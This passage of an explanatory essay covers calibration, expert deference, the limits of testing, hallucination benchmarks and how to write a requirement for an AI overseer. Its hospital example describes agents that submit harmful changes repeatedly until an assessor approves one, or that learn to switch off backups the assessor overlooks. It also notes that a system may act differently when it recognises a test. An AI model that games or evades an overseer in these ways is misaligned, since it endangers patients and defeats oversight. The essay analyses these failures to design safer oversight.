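Cora can stay calibrated without looking at the sky, as long as she knows the local base rate of rain. Once she knows it, she needs as little effort to meet her requirement as the program that always abstains needed to meet its own. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella learns nothing from her that they couldn't find in an almanac. Eli is miscalibrated, but someone who noticed his habit could tell from his forecast exactly which days would be wet.

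Calibration can also hide errors that cancel out. If it rains on half of all winter days and a tenth of all summer days, and the seasons are equally long, Cora is calibrated over the year and wrong in both seasons. We could require calibration in each season separately, but she would then only need to learn two base rates instead of one. (Even a loose form of calibration can be out of reach, as Panigrahy and Sharan showed with a program that reacts to the assessor's own probabilities.)

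### Adopting the expert's credence

Another approach is to ask how someone who relies on a reasoner should respond to its probabilities. In 1984, Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle, which addresses this question for a person's own future opinions. Under this principle, your current credence in rain, conditional on your having credence 0.7 in it tomorrow, should be 0.7.

The same idea applies to other people. Let π be your credences and P the expert's, whatever they turn out to be, and let π(p | q) be your credence in p on the supposition that q. The expert principle is then:

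π(p | P(p) = x) = x

When you learn that the expert's credence in p is x, you adopt x as your own credence in p. This resembles calibration, except that it uses your probabilities instead of counted frequencies.

Nobody should treat every source this way. Ulysses knew that the sirens' song would unhinge him, so he had no reason to adopt the opinions he would have while listening to it. Van Fraassen (1995) generalised his principle and replied to critics, whose examples mostly resembled this story. Such examples are a weak objection to a reliability requirement, because the requirement is supposed to separate sources that deserve this treatment from those that don't. Experts who are sane but have doubts about themselves pose a more serious difficulty.

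### The unmarked clock

Timothy Williamson devised an example that shows this, and David Christensen adapted it. In *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, Elga (2013) defines the "expert" as the credences that would be perfectly rational for you in your situation. You glance at an unmarked clock whose minute hand jumps from one minute to the next. It reads 12:17, but your eyes can't distinguish neighbouring minutes. So it is rational to have about 33 per cent credence in each of 12:16, 12:17 and 12:18, and to be 99 per cent confident of H, the proposition that the time is one of these three. If the hand had pointed to 12:18, it would have been rational to divide your credence among 12:17, 12:18 and 12:19 instead.

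Now ask whether 99 per cent is the right level of confidence in H.

- If the time is 12:17, it is.
- If the time is 12:16 or 12:18, the right level is 66 per cent, because one of the three minutes you should then take seriously lies outside H.
- If the time is anything else, the right level is lower still.

You can work all this out, so you think 99 per cent is definitely not too low and probably too high. That sounds irrational. If the expert principle were correct, your credence in H would have to be the average of the levels that might be right, weighted by how likely you think each is. That average is only about 77 per cent.

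Elga argues that your 99 per cent confidence is fine and the averaging is wrong. Suppose you learn that the rational level is 66 per cent. The time must then be 12:16 or 12:18, so H is true, and you should become certain of it. Learning the expert's credence has given you information that the expert lacks. Elga contrasts this with Pangloss, who is 99 per cent confident that some peace talks will succeed, though he knows that he is often too optimistic and never too pessimistic. Learning that 66 per cent was the rational level would give Pangloss no special reason to expect success, so he should lower his confidence to about 66 per cent.

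The conflict does not depend on the details of the clock. Let P′ be any credence function that you think might be the expert's.

1. On the supposition that P′ is the expert's, you are certain that P′ is the expert's.
2. By the expert principle, on that supposition your credences match P′.
3. So P′ must itself be certain that it is the expert's.

The expert principle therefore fits only experts who have no doubts of this kind, and some of these doubts are reasonable. In another of Elga's examples, ground control warns a pilot that he will very probably run short of oxygen, which would slightly impair his reasoning without his noticing. In fact his air stays normal and he reasons perfectly, but it would be reckless of him to be sure that he does.

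Elga's revised principle removes the expert's disadvantage:

π(p | P′ is the expert's) = P′(p | P′ is the expert's)

You adopt the credences the expert would have after learning what you learned. In the clock case, suppose the rational credences are the ones appropriate to 12:18. Given that information, those credences would also put all their weight on 12:18, and therefore on H, so you and the expert agree.

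McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, replies that ideal agents are subject only to random error, not systematic error, and that Christensen and Elga ignore this. The complaint has some merit, since an error known to go in only one direction doesn't look random. But the three-line proof uses no premise about the direction of any error, so an expert who is at all unsure of its own credences will still break the original principle, however the clock is best described.

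### An expert who always backs the wrong answer

Elga's principle has the opposite fault, because some terrible experts satisfy it. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two possibilities. Suppose a painting is either genuine or a forgery, and you have credence 0.5 in each. An appraiser has credence 0.2 that it is genuine if it is genuine, and 0.8 if it is a forgery. She is also unsure which of these two states of mind she is in.

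If you learn that she is in the 0.2 state, you can infer that the painting is genuine, and she could infer the same if someone told her which state she is in. The two of you would then agree, as the revised principle requires. But nobody should follow her advice, because she would always bet on the wrong answer.

To exclude her, Dorst and colleagues propose a condition that they call total trust. It concerns quantities, meaning anything that has a numerical value in each possible situation, such as the profit from buying the painting. An estimate of a quantity is the average of its possible values, weighted by credence. Writing E_π(X) for your estimate of X and E_P(X) for the expert's, you totally trust the expert if, for every quantity X and every number t:

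**E_π(X | E_P(X) ≥ t) ≥ t**

In words, if you learn that the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least t, your own estimate is then at least t. Credences are a special case, since a proposition can be treated as a quantity that is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If you learn that the expert is at least 90 per cent confident of something, you should be at least 90 per cent confident of it too. The bad appraiser fails this test, because if you learn that she is at least 80 per cent confident that the painting is genuine, you should be certain that it is a forgery.

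The condition tolerates self-doubt because it is one-sided. You may end up more confident than the expert, as you did with the clock, but not less. (The logical induction program trusts its own later probabilities in much the same one-sided way.)

### Letting the expert decide

A better appraiser in her place would have credence 0.9 that the painting is genuine when it is, and 0.2 when it is a forgery. The painting costs 60 and is worth 100 if genuine and nothing if not.

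| | Painting is genuine | Painting is a forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Your credence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Profit from buying | 40 | −60 |
| Her estimate of that profit | 30 | −40 |
| Her decision | Buy | Decline |
| Result of letting her decide | 40 | 0 |

On your own, you would estimate the profit from buying at −10 and decline, for a result of 0. If you let her decide, you expect a profit of 20. Total trust also holds. If you learned that her estimate is at least 30, you would conclude that the painting is genuine and raise your own estimate to 40. But the original expert principle fails, because if you learned that her credence is 0.9, you would raise yours to 1.

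Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust an expert if and only if, for every decision you might face, you expect to do at least as well by letting the expert choose as by choosing any option yourself.

The reason trust makes delegation worthwhile is easiest to see with two options, X and Y. She picks X when she estimates that X − Y is positive, and by total trust you expect X to be at least as good as Y in those cases. The condition also works in reverse, so if you learn that an estimate of hers is at most t, yours is at most t too. You therefore expect Y to be at least as good as X when she picks Y. So by your own estimates, following her is no worse than always taking X or always taking Y. The proof for more options is considerably longer.

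The other direction works by constructing a decision that you would not want her to make.

1. Suppose that total trust fails. For some X and t, on learning that her estimate of X is at least t, you would estimate X at less than t.
2. Offer her a choice between X and a fixed sum s. Put s just below t, but above your estimate from line 1 and above any estimate of hers that is less than t.
3. She takes X exactly when her estimate of it is at least t, and otherwise takes s.
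4. Whenever she takes X, you expect it to be worth less than s. You would therefore prefer to take s every time.

Trusting the expert's credences in propositions, without bringing in quantities, is not enough for delegation. Kevin Dorst had earlier conjectured that a condition of this kind, covering credences and conditional credences, was equivalent to delegation, but he and his colleagues used a computer to find a counterexample. It has three possible situations and a bet that pays 29 in situation 1, loses 3 in situation 2 and loses 13 in situation 3.

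| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Estimate of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your credences | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| Expert's credences in situation 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| Expert's credences in situation 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Expert's credences in situation 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

You trust this expert on every proposition, whether you consider it alone or suppose that any other proposition is true. But the expert would accept the bet in all three situations, and you expect the bet to lose money.

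### Trust and accuracy

Total trust can also be defined in terms of accuracy rather than decisions. Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust an expert about a quantity exactly when, on every reasonable measure of accuracy, you expect the expert's estimate of it to be more accurate than yours (or equally accurate, if you are sure the two estimates coincide). A measure is reasonable if anyone who uses it expects their own estimate to score better than any other particular number. The result builds on work by Benjamin Levinstein and Catrin Campbell-Moore.

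It depends on including every such measure. In one of their examples, you expect the expert to have a better Brier score than you on every proposition. But if you learned that the expert was at least 90 per cent confident of a certain proposition, you would be only 80 per cent confident of it. Some philosophers think the Brier score is the only legitimate measure, and they would have to accept that expecting someone to be more accurate than you is not always a reason to let them decide.

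### How much the expert has to know

When t is 1, total trust requires something close to infallibility. If you learn that the expert is certain of p, you must be certain of p too, so you must give zero probability to any situation in which the expert is certain of a falsehood. In the schema, M is being certain, D is every proposition, and R contains the situations that you think might be actual. Total trust is more lenient below certainty, since an expert who is 90 per cent confident may be wrong, provided that you give this a probability of at most 10 per cent.

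Total trust does not require complete knowledge. The good appraiser is never certain whether a painting is genuine. She does not have to be certain of her own credences either, although an expert who is certain of something must also be certain that she is certain of it.

A forecaster doesn't even have to be calibrated for you to trust her on a limited subject. Suppose you think that four kinds of day are equally likely, and that it rains only on the first two. She is certain of rain on the first kind, gives it a 60 per cent chance on the second and third, and is certain of dry weather on the fourth. When she says 60 per cent, your credence in rain is only a half. But if you learn only that she gives rain at least a 60 per cent chance, the day could be any of the first three kinds, so your credence is two thirds. Dorst and colleagues show that you totally trust her about rain and would let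 her make any decision that depends only on rain. They conjecture that trust on a limited subject always justifies delegation on that subject, but this is an open question.

Total trust, like calibration, can be easy to satisfy. An expert whose credences are always identical to yours would pass, because learning that her estimate was at least t would tell you nothing new, and your own estimate would already be at least t. Letting her decide for you would leave your decisions no better or worse. A requirement would therefore also need to specify how much better her decisions must be than yours, just as a ban on error needs a minimum coverage. With the better appraiser, the gain was 20 on a painting priced at 60.

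### Whose probabilities count

The truster makes all these estimates, so the same expert can deserve total trust from one person and not from another. Dorst and colleagues prove that total trust requires your credences to be an average of those you think the expert might have. If you totally trust the better appraiser, your credence that the painting is genuine has to lie between 0.2 and 0.9. Suppose that it is 0.95 and the price is 92. You would estimate a profit of 3 and buy, but she would estimate a loss of 2 and decline even if the painting were genuine, so you would not want to let her decide.

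Total trust can also be misplaced, because you may be wrong about how the expert's credences relate to the facts. Suppose half the paintings on the market are genuine, and the appraiser is 90 per cent confident that each of these is genuine. One forgery in five is good enough to make her equally confident. A buyer who has never heard of these forgeries totally trusts her. Out of 100 paintings, the appraiser will be 90 per cent confident about each of 60, of which only 50 are genuine.

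If each painting costs 85, she will buy all 60 paintings. The buyer makes 15 on each of the 50 genuine ones and loses 85 on each of the 10 forgeries, for a total loss of 100. At a price of 60, the same purchases would earn the buyer 1,400. Total trust covers decisions at every price, so someone who knew about the good forgeries could not totally trust her. They could still sensibly let her buy paintings at 60.

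## Can testing show that a system could not be wrong?

The buyer lost money because he had never heard of the good forgeries. He could have first tested the appraiser on paintings whose origin he knew, but the test would have exposed her weakness only if it included some of those forgeries.

### What a run without errors establishes

Suppose that a system has probability p of being wrong on each question drawn at random from some population, independently of the other questions. The probability that it gets through n questions without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 0.05:

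(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without an error, the bound is one error in 1,000. A system with exactly that error rate would pass such a test about one time in twenty, and would give about 1,000 wrong answers per million questions. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million error-free trials. A single error in 3,000 trials would raise the bound from one in 1,000 to about one in 630.

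The bound of 3/n never reaches zero for any finite number of trials, and it concerns only how often errors occur. As in the lottery example, an error can be rare and still be nearby. Suppose the system is always wrong about a kind of question that makes up one in ten million of the population. The chance that 3,000 random trials include any such question is 0.03 per cent.

Testing puts no bound on the error rate for questions from outside the population it sampled. Ben, from the four-world model, would be right about the lamp in every test on 3,000 rainy nights, but would still mistake moonlight for lamplight on the first dry night with the lamp off. A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test, in which case its test answers are not a fair sample of its ordinary ones.

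György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, distinguish statistical learning, which aims for a low average error over a distribution of inputs, from exact learning, which aims for correctness on every input. They cite experiments in which transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, learned to solve simple reasoning problems. The networks made no mistakes on new problems from the training distribution but did no better than chance on problems from a different distribution.

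György and colleagues want developers to aim for exact learning in deductive reasoning, where the rules settle which answers are correct for every well-formed problem. They accept that this is impossible for tasks such as image recognition, where only the data define the correct answer. Many of the failures they list involve older models, and they acknowledge that newer models often no longer have the reported problems. But a developer who fixes problems as people find them still has evidence only about the cases people have tried.

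### What can rule out untested errors

One error shows that a system is fallible, but showing that it could not be wrong requires an exhaustive check, a proof, or an argument about how the system works.

Testing every possible input is feasible when the set of inputs is small enough. A program that adds two 16-bit numbers has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer that tests a million per second can try them all in 72 minutes. With 64-bit numbers, the same check would take about 10²⁵ years. The result of an exhaustive check holds only if the program always gives the same output for the same input.

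A proof can cover more inputs than anyone could test, but it applies to the program as written. Someone who relies on the running program must also assume that the hardware carries out the instructions correctly.

An argument about the mechanism can be much less formal. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, passes well-formed calculations to a calculator, and otherwise answers "I don't know". If the database and the calculator are correct, the system can't give a false answer, and nobody has to test every sum to establish this. The argument for unanimous predictions has the same form, and realizability is one of its premises.

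Each of these methods depends on assumptions, and testing can help check them. For example, the designers of the question-answering system could compare every database entry with a reference book, which is far less work than testing every question a user might type.

### Computational reliabilism

This kind of argument is hard to give for a system whose workings nobody can follow. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know everything about it that is relevant to believing its results. Large simulations and language models are opaque to everyone in this sense.

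Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism in 2018 to explain how people could still be justified in believing the results. It adapts process reliabilism to computers, so that a person's belief in a result is justified if the computational process behind it tends to lead to true beliefs. They also expect the person to have reasons for thinking that the process is reliable, and suggest four sources of such reasons:

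- verification and validation, which check the program against its specification and against the world
- robustness analysis, which examines whether the results survive changes in the assumptions
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept this approach but argue that a good success rate for the computer is not enough. Their example is a rescue robot that helps police investigate places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. If the screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced officer may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore lead to reliable beliefs in one user and unreliable beliefs in another, so M in the schema has to include how the user interprets the output.

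They also argue that the success rate a process needs depends on how bad an error would be. Someone may reasonably assume that a bank opens on Saturday if being wrong would mean a small fine, but should check the hours if a mistake would be disastrous. Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes affect what a person knows. Someone setting a requirement doesn't have to settle this, because higher stakes are a good reason to demand more evidence either way.

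The robot's radiation map is the clearest example of what a record of success can miss. Its designers built it to detect radiation from solid objects, but in a contaminated laboratory the radiation may come from something else. A perfect record with solid sources would give the police no reason to trust the map there. Someone who knows how the map works can predict this problem. Schmidt and Blatt therefore want independent certifiers to receive a "construction model" that lists the main components, the design choices and the problems the developers expect.

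A construction model can support an argument about the mechanism, and robustness analysis can extend the evidence to some untried conditions. But computational reliabilism requires only that a process tend to produce true beliefs. A process that meets this standard can still sometimes produce false ones, so meeting it makes trust reasonable but does not show that error is impossible.

### Why most scoring favours guessing

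Tests can still measure how often a system gives false answers, as long as the scoring distinguishes them from abstentions. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks for language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one allowed partial credit. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention.

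Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and each can answer 60 correctly without guessing. Model A abstains on the other 40. Model B guesses and gets 10 of them right.

| | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Model B | 70 | 30 | 70 | 40 | −20 |

Developers who choose between models by accuracy will prefer B, although both know the same amount and only B makes false claims.

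Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each question. It tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a correct one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. When t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 80 per cent likely to be right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70 per cent it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should abstain. (The 2025 preprint gives this penalty as 2, which is a slip.)

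A threshold of 0.99 makes the penalty 99, and 0.999 makes it 999. No finite penalty completely bans errors, since a model that is sure enough will still gain by answering.

Scoring is only part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation. They also prove that the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, tends to produce errors even if the text contains none. Suppose that 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of facts seen once to indicate how many remain unseen. A model that reproduces the statistics of the text will state birthdays for people who do not appear in it, so Kalai and colleagues expect the model to be wrong about at least 20 per cent of birthdays. A model at this stage could avoid such errors only by being miscalibrated about how often statements occur in the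 text.

OpenAI's research summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, states that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can avoid false answers by abstaining.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the research, tested four models on 4,326 factual questions. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44 to 14 per cent, but its correct answers also fell from 49 to 42 per cent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

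They then told the models the penalty for errors. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. The four were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

### Whether models that know more assert fewer falsehoods

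*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that records correct and false answers separately. A model can do well without complete knowledge if it abstains when it lacks the answer. The benchmark has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, the sciences and the humanities. The models have no search tools and are told to abstain unless they are confident. Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

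If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in these four groups, the benchmark reports:

- accuracy: c/(c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate: i/(p + i + a), the share of false answers among the questions that the model did not get right
- net score: 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5. It ranges from −100 to 100, and a model that always abstained would score 0. In November 2025, that score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested.

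GPT-5 was among the two most accurate models at that time, with 39 per cent of answers correct, but its hallucination rate was 81 per cent, so it gave false answers to about 49 per cent of all the questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16 per cent right, but its hallucination rate was 26 per cent, so it gave false answers to about 22 per cent, less than half as many as GPT-5.

The best models have improved greatly since then. The highest net score in November 2025 was 4.8. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon now ranks first with 54 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' benchmark. The new edition leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so the improvement is probably larger than the difference between these two scores.

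The most accurate model is still not the one that makes the fewest false claims. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent, but its net score of 46 implies that it is wrong on about 22 per cent of questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11 per cent and its net score together imply that it is right on about 58.5 per cent and wrong on about 4.5 per cent. The table shows how each model's same answers would score with higher penalties for errors.

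| | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 | Score with a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.5 | 4.5 | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models had no instruction about the higher penalties, and might have abstained more if they had known of them.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent. Since it isn't among the top three on net score, it can't have answered more than about 48 per cent of the questions correctly. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 1 per cent for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. In the current edition and two earlier ones from 2026, none of the three most accurate entries was among the three with the lowest hallucination rates.

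These lists cover only the leading models, so they do not show how knowledge and false answers are related across all models. The hallucination rate can also be unfair to models that know more, because the questions they fail to answer correctly are a different and probably harder set. But Fable 5.1 also gives nearly five times as many false answers as Carbon across all questions, so knowing more does not guarantee fewer false answers.

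None of these models is close to error-free. Even if one had given no false answers to the original 6,000 questions, the 3/n bound would allow up to one false answer in 2,000 on similar questions.

### Teaching a model when to abstain

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer that an expert could give. AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, also tests whether models recognise questions that have no answer. According to Ravikumar, it covers 20 datasets, and Kirichenko's team found that extra training for reasoning made models 24 per cent worse at abstaining on average. They got worse even in subjects that the training had covered. This may be because the training rewards a correct final answer and gives nothing for abstaining, just as accuracy scoring does.

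The 24 per cent figure comes from only two pairs of models, so it is weak evidence about reasoning training in general. The low hallucination rates of some 2026 models suggest that developers can make capable models abstain much more. But these rates don't directly contradict AbstentionBench, because a model might be good at abstaining when it lacks a fact and still try to answer unanswerable questions.

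Some researchers have tried to train this ability directly. Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded behaviour more likely, and needed no human labels during training:

1. The model writes tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself.
2. It judges each task eight times.
3. The reward is the share of those judgements that agree with the majority. If six of the eight are "feasible", the reward is 0.75.
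4. The training program updates the model and repeats the process, for up to 30 rounds.

To measure progress, the researchers had each model write more tasks and checked whether its later judgements matched its original labels. Agreement rose from 33.6 to 43.0 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 39.2 to 48.3 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B, though progress had nearly stopped by the end. The "28%" gain in the paper's abstract is Llama's relative improvement, and the absolute gain is about 9 percentage points.

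Both the reward and this measure depend on the model's judgments agreeing with each other. A model that called every task feasible would get the full reward each time, no matter how many of the tasks it would fail. Kale and Dhami noticed a related problem during training, when the models began to write very easy or very complicated tasks that were simple to judge consistently. They added filters to remove such tasks.

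Kale and Dhami also used an outside test with 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions. They measured F1, which combines the share of relevant cases a model finds with how often it is right when it reports one. Llama's score rose from 56.1 to 63.1 per cent, and Qwen's from 62.2 to 68.3 per cent. This is better evidence of improvement because the labels did not come from the model. But they compared the trained models only with the untrained versions, so the results do not show whether their method is better than other ways of teaching a model to abstain.

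### A single remedy for three problems

In September 2026, Ravikumar argued that three findings about unreliable reasoning all point to calibrated abstention as the missing ability.

- Yin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes models more likely to call tools that are unavailable, even when the training consists only of maths problems.
- Suleymanov and colleagues had models revise their own text to remove sensitive inferences. GPT-5 rewrote the passages, while smaller models cut 50 to 73 per cent of the text.
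- The consistent reasoning paradox shows that some systems must make mistakes unless they can abstain.

The tool experiments fit the argument well, because a model without the right tool should admit that it can't do the task. The experiments on sensitive text fit much less well, since a model that withholds private information may still know it. Ravikumar accepts that this is a policy refusal and leaves it out of the proposed scoring. Since the paradox does not apply directly to current language models, the argument depends mostly on the tool experiments and AbstentionBench.

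Ravikumar would give up the claim if a single method solved the tool problem, the cutting of text and the decline found by AbstentionBench without using abstention. This makes the claim too easy to keep, because it would survive even if researchers solved each problem separately without abstention. There would then be little reason to think that the three problems had a common remedy.

Ravikumar's complaint that leading benchmarks give no credit for abstaining is partly out of date, because it relies on four tests published between 2019 and 2021. The main index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* has nine tests, including AA-Omniscience but none of those four. A developer who wants to do well on this index now has some reason to reduce false answers, though eight of the nine tests measure other things.

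The proposed changes to benchmarks are useful whether or not the three findings have a common cause. One is to report scores for a range of penalties, because the ranking can depend on the penalty. When Ravikumar rescored eight models from 2024 on a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o1-preview came first with a penalty of 1 and fifth with a penalty of 2. Another is to report abstentions by user group, since a model might rarely make false medical claims in Swahili only because it declines most medical questions in that language.

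## How would the requirement be written for an assessor or overseer of AI systems?

An assessor is any person or system that judges claims, plans or outputs on which others will rely, and an overseer is an assessor with the power to approve or stop them. An assessor often has to judge things whose effects nobody has seen yet, whereas a benchmark question has a known answer and a false reply only lowers the model's score. Suppose a hospital lets AI agents propose changes to its computer systems, and a program checks each change before it takes effect.

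### Two kinds of mistake

If the program approves a harmful change, patients' records could be wiped, but if it refuses a harmless one, an agent usually only has to find another way to do the job. It therefore makes sense to ban false approvals and tolerate some false refusals, as with the spam filter.

Suppose two assessors review the same 1,000 proposed changes, 50 of them harmful. The decisive assessor gives a verdict on every change. It approves all 950 harmless ones and refuses 48 of the harmful ones, but approves the other two. The cautious assessor approves 600 changes, all harmless, and refers the other 400, which include all 50 harmful ones.

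The decisive assessor is right 99.8 per cent of the time. Whether the cautious one is better depends on what happens to the changes it refers. In the table, a harmful change costs the hospital £100,000, a human review costs £200, and giving up a harmless change costs £1,000.

| Assessor | What happens to the 400 referred changes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | (none referred) | £200,000 |
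| Cautious | A reviewer stops all 50 harmful ones | £80,000 |
| Cautious | A reviewer stops 48 harmful ones and misses two | £280,000 |
| Cautious | There is no reviewer, and the hospital drops them all | £350,000 |
| Cautious | There is no reviewer, and the hospital makes them all | £5,000,000 |
| Cautious | A reviewer stops all 50, but five urgent security fixes have to wait, at £50,000 each | £330,000 |

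With a perfect reviewer and no urgent changes, the cautious assessor is cheaper if a harmful change costs more than 200 reviews. If the hospital has no reviewer and drops all 400 changes that needed review, the cautious assessor is cheaper only if a harmful change costs more than losing 175 harmless ones. A disaster could easily cost that much. If each harmful change cost £10 million, the decisive assessor would cost £20 million, while dropping the 400 changes would still cost £350,000.

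If the reviewer misses two harmful changes, as many get through as with the decisive assessor, so the hospital pays for 400 reviews and gains nothing, however bad the harm is. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of how scientists supervise AI agents in a computational biology laboratory, argues that a supervisor needs adequate knowledge of the system, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. It also warns that people become complacent about agents that nearly always work. Referral may reduce this complacency a little, because one in eight referred changes is harmful, compared with one in twenty of all changes.

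The trial is weak evidence that the cautious assessor never approves a harmful change. It included only 50 harmful changes, and an assessor that approves 6 per cent of such changes on average would approve none of the 50 about one time in twenty. A 6 per cent rate would be worse than that of the decisive assessor, which approved 4 per cent.

### Changes chosen to get past the assessor

An error that is rare on average may become common once somebody benefits from it. Liang, Steinhardt and Khani (2016), in *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning*, describe a system that errs in 1 per cent of cases and point out that adversaries or agents pursuing a goal could drive it into those cases.

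For example, an agent might keep submitting variations of the same harmful change to the decisive assessor. If each variation has an independent 4 per cent chance of approval, the chance that at least one is approved is 87 per cent after 50 attempts and 98 per cent after 100. An agent that knows which harmful changes the assessor wrongly approves needs only one attempt.

Agents can cause harm through the assessor's mistakes without intending to. Suppose the hospital rewards its agents for making the systems faster, and the assessor overlooks changes that do this by switching off backups. Agents that try many changes and keep the fastest ones that pass will tend to switch off backups.

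Ordinary testing is a poor way to find such errors in advance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that testers examined ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

The range of situations, R, therefore has to include every change the agents could submit, even after studying the assessor's code and past verdicts. Some of these changes might contain a copy of the assessor, like the programs that Panigrahy and Sharan constructed, and the assessor would have to abstain on them. Coverage can't be required across all of R, because agents could submit only obscure changes and force the assessor to refer them all.

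### A written requirement

For the hospital, the requirement could have six parts:

1. **Verdicts.** The ban on error applies only to approvals.
2. **Claims.** By approving a change, the assessor asserts that it will cause none of the harms on a published list within a year.
3. **Situations.** The ban covers every change the agents could submit, as long as the hospital's equipment is in one of the states listed in its manual.
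4. **Procedure.** The assessor is a particular version of the program, it sees the full code of each change, and staff treat anything other than an explicit approval as no approval.
5. **Abstention.** No change takes effect without approval. The program sends unapproved changes to a named reviewer with its reasons, and urgent security fixes go to someone who is on call.
6. **Coverage.** The assessor approves at least 60 per cent of the harmless changes in an ordinary month.

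Parts 1 to 4 fill in the schema with R, D and M:

**In every situation in R, for every change x that the agents could submit, if M approves x, then x causes none of the listed harms.**

The cautious assessor approved 600 of 950 harmless changes, or 63 per cent, so it meets the coverage condition. A program that refused every change would satisfy the formula but fail part 6.

The assessor doesn't have to know everything about the hospital, but it needs good enough grounds for each approval. Researchers have suggested getting these grounds from a formal proof, a contest between AI systems, or a probability distribution over theories of the world.

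### Proofs about a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches that combine three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

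One of their examples is an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave the same as the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. The world model describes the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. The proof does not cover attacks that the model leaves out.

Finding a proof may take a powerful AI system, but a verifier with a few hundred lines of code can check it. The people who rely on the proof don't need to understand the AI system or even the proof, as long as they can trust the verifier, the world model and the specification.

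The world model doesn't have to be complete either. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of things people might do, without giving probabilities, and requiring the verifier to show that the specification holds for all of them. A larger set gives more protection but makes harmless actions harder to approve. For example, if the model for a self-driving car allows pedestrians to leap into the road at any moment, it may be impossible to prove that the car is safe unless it is parked.

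The highest level on their scale for world models requires the specification to hold in all possible worlds, so it uses no model. This is as demanding as infallibility. They suggest it may suit some engineered parts, such as sensors, but accept that nobody could be this rigorous about social phenomena.

If the world model may be wrong, the guarantee weakens with time. Suppose a proof covers n steps and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the system should then meet the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this minimum is 90 per cent for 1,000 steps and 37 per cent for 10,000.

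Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the possible objection that the world is too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. First, a model can include its own uncertainty. Second, an AI system would need accurate predictions to reliably carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, so if such systems are possible, good models should be too. Third, every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

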